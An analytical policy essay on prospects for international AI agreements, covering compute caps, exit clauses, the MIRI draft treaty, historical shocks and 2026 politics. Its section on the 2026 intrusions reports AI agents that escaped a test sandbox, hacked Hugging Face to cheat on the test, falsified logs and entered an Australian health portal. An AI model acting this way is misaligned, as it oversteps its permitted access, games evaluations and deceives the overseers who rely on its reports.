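In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different shared measure, based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan replied that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, score almost the same on this measure (about 0.904, where lower is better) but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of abilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, at 0.876, but scores only 137 on the index. A limit based on prediction would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o1. IT之家's *Anthropic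 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with outside auditors stationed inside companies. That would be more accurate than a cap on computing, but outsiders would see more of a company's secrets.

Models with downloadable weights add to the difficulty. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months. A cap on new training runs does not affect copies that people already have, so the MIRI draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. At the speed used in the table, 100 chips could perform that many in 12 days, so this may be the hardest of the draft's limits to enforce.

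### How would the limits end?

Governments will also want to know how they could get out of an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for an event that would lead them to raise the cap. A good condition should reflect the real danger, be easy to verify, leave governments enough sovereignty and have worked in earlier treaties.

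No single condition does all of this well. Everyone can verify a fixed end date, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without accidents would also be easy to confirm, but it would be weak evidence about the safety of more powerful models not yet built. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough. Governments might disagree with the council, though, and object to letting it decide.

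Finke recommends combining several of these ideas. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw with four months' notice after "extraordinary events".

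Exits are this easy because governments will probably change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects. Finke argues that a government that has kept too little sovereignty is more likely to break the agreement, particularly if the other parties cannot shut down its data centres and it risks mainly its reputation.

An exit clause can reduce violations by governments that join in good faith and later change their view, but it cannot replace inspections, because it is less likely to stop a government that means to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members leave with three months' notice, but the Soviet Union stayed in and ran a secret weapons programme. By staying, it avoided warning its rivals and benefited from their restraint.

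Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. The notice period does little to prevent breakout, because a departing member with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations 12 days after it expired. Inspections would have to continue until then, and the other members would need a plan for the day it ended. They would also have to allow for an American exit in particular, because the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement.

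### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The MIRI draft asks for far more. Its authors want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify this. A host government would have to:

- ban all training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk;
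- let American and Chinese inspectors approve or refuse each run between 10^22 and 10^24 on site, after seeing all the code and data under supervision;
- move every group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites within 120 days;
- get approval before moving AI chips from one place to another;
- ban research that would bring superintelligence closer.

The ban on research is a response to better methods, which reduce the computing needed and would otherwise defeat any cap. Compliance with the ban would be especially difficult to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to do so, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

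A council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. The draft therefore gives little power to the kind of independent international body that Trump opposes as "globalist", but it opens American laboratories to China, which he has also ruled out. Its articles on chips make no exception for military data centres. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, which is much less protection than the United States obtained in the nuclear and chemical agreements.

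The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead and could leak secrets, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. It proposes building up to the treaty in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and openness.

| | Finke's agreement | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A cap whose level governments would negotiate | A ban above 10^24 operations and approval above 10^22 |
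| Research | No limits | A ban on work towards superintelligence |
| Checks | Enough to verify the cap | Continuous monitoring of chips, with foreign inspectors on site |
| If governments cannot agree on what comes next | The cap ends after five years unless they extend it | The limits stay |
| New powers a host would need | To stop large training runs and have someone check them | Also to relocate private chips, admit foreign inspectors and restrict research |

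The fourth row may matter as much to negotiators as the size of the cap. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted the limits to end could refuse to extend them. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could keep them in force by refusing to relax them, even if most experts thought the danger had passed.

Neither host government is ready for even the lighter version. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's institute. The Chinese government has more legal power over its companies, but it divides supervision among several agencies and has no equivalent testing centre. Both governments could correct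 this without a treaty or foreign inspectors. Until they do, neither will know enough about its own developers to vouch for them to the other.

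## What turns a refusing government into a willing one?

A serious AI accident might frighten governments into accepting rules, as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did. During the crisis, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to President Kennedy. Eight months later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Voters, developers, legislators and a changing view of who leads in AI could also make governments more willing to accept rules.

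### What kind of rule does a shock produce?

| Shock | What followed | Time taken | What governments accepted | What they left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | A direct link between the two capitals | The missiles |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 10 months | No tests in the air, in space or under water | Underground tests |
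| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two IAEA conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | A duty to warn, and procedures for giving help | How governments run their reactors |
| COVID-19, from early 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | Over 5 years | General duties to prevent and prepare for pandemics | National decisions on lockdowns and vaccination |

The missile crisis was only one cause of the test ban. Governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and public alarm over radioactive fallout began even earlier. The talks had stalled over underground explosions, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and finished the treaty in less than two weeks. Each side could detect the other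 kinds of test from outside, so no inspector had to enter either country. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, the Soviet government told the public nothing for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, IAEA members adopted two conventions, and the Soviet Union signed both. One requires a government to warn others at once about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how governments ask for and provide help. The drafters could start from guidelines the agency had already published on both subjects. Governments didn't agree on a convention about reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on reports that members review together. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Switzerland proposed stricter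 binding rules on reactor design, but in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

COVID-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl but led to weaker international rules. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. The agreement denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The United States had left the talks that January, and in July it also rejected amendments to the WHO's separate health regulations. Before countries could sign the agreement, they still had to settle an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of the vaccines, while richer ones wanted to protect their drug companies.

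The number of deaths is therefore a poor predictor of what governments will accept. Governments acted quickly when they wanted the same thing, already had a draft and gave up little. Those conditions favour hotlines and duties to warn. Rules that let inspectors into buildings take longer, even after a serious scare. Governments took six years to agree on wider powers for the IAEA after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered.

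### What the AI intrusions of 2026 changed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on several of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It did so to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their activity. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed breaches by their own agents.

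The intrusion in Australia had happened a month earlier, but the government did not know about it. An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company says it learned of the breach in August and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

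Australia has responded most firmly. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised a regulator that could test models and impose large penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but in the text quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review advised the government only to "consider" it. Parliament could still pass a milder law than the headlines suggest. A reporting law would cover American companies that operate in Australia but would not require anything of Washington.

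The White House first responded to the Hugging Face breach by monitoring it (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Its testing scheme, which dated from June, before either breach was public, remained voluntary afterwards. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press (2026). The accord he signed with technology executives that month covers such break-ins but is voluntary.

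Congress reacted faster but had passed nothing by the end of November. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. It probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

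The intrusions may have had more effect on diplomacy. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue, before any of this was known, so the breaches cannot explain the talks. But the plan for an incident channel came in September, after both disclosures. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent entering websites without permission would be a likely reason to use it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports Christopher LaRoche's argument, made in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November, that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not attacking. The channel would address that danger, and the hotline of 1963 met a similar need.

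So far, the 2026 intrusions fit the pattern of earlier shocks. They strengthened the case for warnings between governments but have not led any host government to accept inspections or a limit on training. They also caused little visible harm. An accident that shut down hospitals or a power grid would create more pressure, but the pandemic gives reason to doubt that more harm would automatically bring stricter rules. If each government blamed the other for the accident, they could race faster.

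In late November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools had made it possible. He said Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Britain already supported international rules, so the attack only gave Burnham a stronger argument for them.

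### Do voters want international rules?

Most Americans want stricter rules than they have. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked adults whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Eighty-six percent said yes and 9 percent said no. When offered four choices about pace, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Another 14 percent chose the current pace and 5 percent a faster one, according to Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

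Support weakens when pollsters mention falling behind. In a Politico poll the same month, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that might mean losing the country's lead (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, the share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as fast as possible rose 14 points, to 33 percent, after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. In the same survey, 74 percent did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

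Few pollsters have asked about international bodies. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey from March and April 2025 that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Among people who picked one of the types of organisation offered, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. But the most common single answer was "none of the above". The question was also about running AI systems, and someone who would trust an international laboratory to do that might still object to foreign inspectors in an American one.

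The closest polling question on a treaty concerns weapons. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments from both sides. Afterwards, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that choose and fire on targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats differed by only two points, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This is better evidence than a quick question because respondents had heard that such a ban could give enemies an advantage. But they heard it in a balanced briefing, whereas a debate over ratification would come with well-funded campaigns on both sides.

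Public opinion also has to affect votes before a government will fear it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In a November exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The two questions are not comparable, and the second mixes AI safety with local anger about electricity bills and construction, but candidates still had good reason to pay attention.

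Trump has less to fear from his own supporters. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI and 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans thought so (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans favour friendly cooperation with China, but 63 percent of Republicans who identify with MAGA would rather limit Chinese power. A president who listened mainly to that group would hear little demand for a joint agreement.

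### Legislators and the companies

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives. Several bills awaiting them would create powers that an international agreement would need. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The American AI Security Act, from a Democrat and a Republican, would give the National Security Agency at least 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

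Trump can veto any of these bills. If everyone voted and every Democrat wanted to override him, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, the same number of Republican senators that an AI treaty would need. In February the White House told Republican leaders in Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting Republican senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5 in a state primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters had other reasons to choose him, but supporting AI rules evidently did not stop him from winning.

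Legislators who want safety rules at home do not necessarily want an agreement with China. At a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, senators disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). House leaders of both parties also support tighter limits on chip sales. Such limits may protect the American lead, but a permanent ban would prevent American negotiators from offering chip sales in return for Chinese restraint.

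The developers' position changed in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was scaling back development too. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," Altman wrote (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards and incident reports (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). Both companies told the Australian parliament that they would welcome being legally required to report breaches by their agents.

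These statements weaken the argument that governments would be forcing regulation on an unwilling industry. They did not persuade Trump, who offered the companies only the voluntary accord. Unlike DuPont, an AI developer that slows down has no substitute to sell and mostly loses ground to competitors. Amodei himself warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. That gives a company reason to want its rivals bound too, but equally good reason to lobby instead for stricter chip controls, which its government is far more willing to provide.

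Lobbying works best when it asks a government to do something it already finds attractive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months cultivating Trump, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by the following May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The decision could bring in revenue and required no foreign oversight. It became a liability when a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset revived congressional interest in export controls.

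### Does a government that feels ahead concede more?

Trump cites the American lead as his reason for refusing to open AI work to China. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in November that confidence in that lead gives Trump "more leeway" to approve talks. The two claims are compatible because a leader who feels safe can agree to talks and still see no reason to make concessions.

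Cold War history supports this combination. In January 1964, when the United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number each side held. The Soviet Union refused because a freeze would have kept it behind. The two countries first agreed to limit these missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. The leading country was willing to talk and even to accept limits, as long as they preserved its lead.

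The Trump administration's record is too short to show which reading is right. It agreed to the incident channel in the same week Trump was stressing the American lead, which fits both readings. It refused the Paris summit statement in February 2025, weeks after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shook American confidence. That fits Chan's reading, but an administration so hostile to regulation might have refused anyway.

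A Chinese model that clearly matched the best American ones would be a better test. If Chan is right, Washington would become more reluctant to talk. If Trump meant what he said about the leading country not sharing, losing the lead would remove his main objection to an exchange. Both might happen, alarm first and bargaining later, as happened with missiles. The perceived gap matters for China too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

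Most Americans do not share Trump's confidence. In June, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 percent of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. Majorities in other polls still wanted slower development, so believing that China leads does not by itself make people want to race.

### What do experts expect?

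Few specialists who followed the 2026 talks expect a binding agreement soon. Before the November summit, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in late September that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

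Melanie Sisson of Brookings also expected no breakthrough in November, though she thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Triolo said that even a working incident channel would first require laws in both countries making companies report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing those reports on. None of them gave a probability. The outcome in Shenzhen was an unwritten understanding about military decisions, which suggests that their caution was justified.

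Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on the more ambitious Manchester Compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He has not said that it would be legally binding. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami summit this month.

Experts can underestimate how fast a deadlock may end. In May 1963, Kennedy told reporters he was not hopeful about a nuclear test ban, even though he had better information than any outside forecaster. His negotiators signed the treaty three months later, but they succeeded by dropping the part that needed inspections. Rivals could detect atmospheric tests from home, and a cap on AI training covers no obvious equivalent that they could detect the same way.

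### A new leader or a new interest?

A government may change its mind because it gets a new leader, or because its circumstances change so much that most possible leaders would reconsider. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both superpowers give up their land-based medium-range missiles. Soviet leaders refused for years, until Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, accepted the idea in 1987, along with inspections that his predecessors had resisted. The Soviet economy had been struggling long before he took over, so the change of leader made a large difference. Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl had opened his eyes to the dangers of nuclear energy, which suggests that a shock may have the most effect when a leader is already inclined to change course.

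The United States changed its position on ozone without changing presidents. Reagan was in office both when DuPont opposed limits and when DuPont later supported them, and no administration since has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol. But American climate policy has changed with elections. Democratic presidents have joined the Paris Agreement twice, and Trump has left it twice.

Most of the visible changes in American AI policy so far have followed elections. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention, and the Trump administration voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. A president who takes office in January 2029 could reverse that position within a week, and a successor could restore it just as quickly.

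A change of interest would show up elsewhere, such as in Republicans supporting audits after Trump has gone, or in developers lobbying for an agreement because they already bear the burdens of one. American companies already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission, and may soon have to report to Australia as well. If Congress passes a reporting law, OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same reason as American banks in the 1980s to want foreign rivals bound by similar rules, and might ask that DeepSeek and Alibaba report too.
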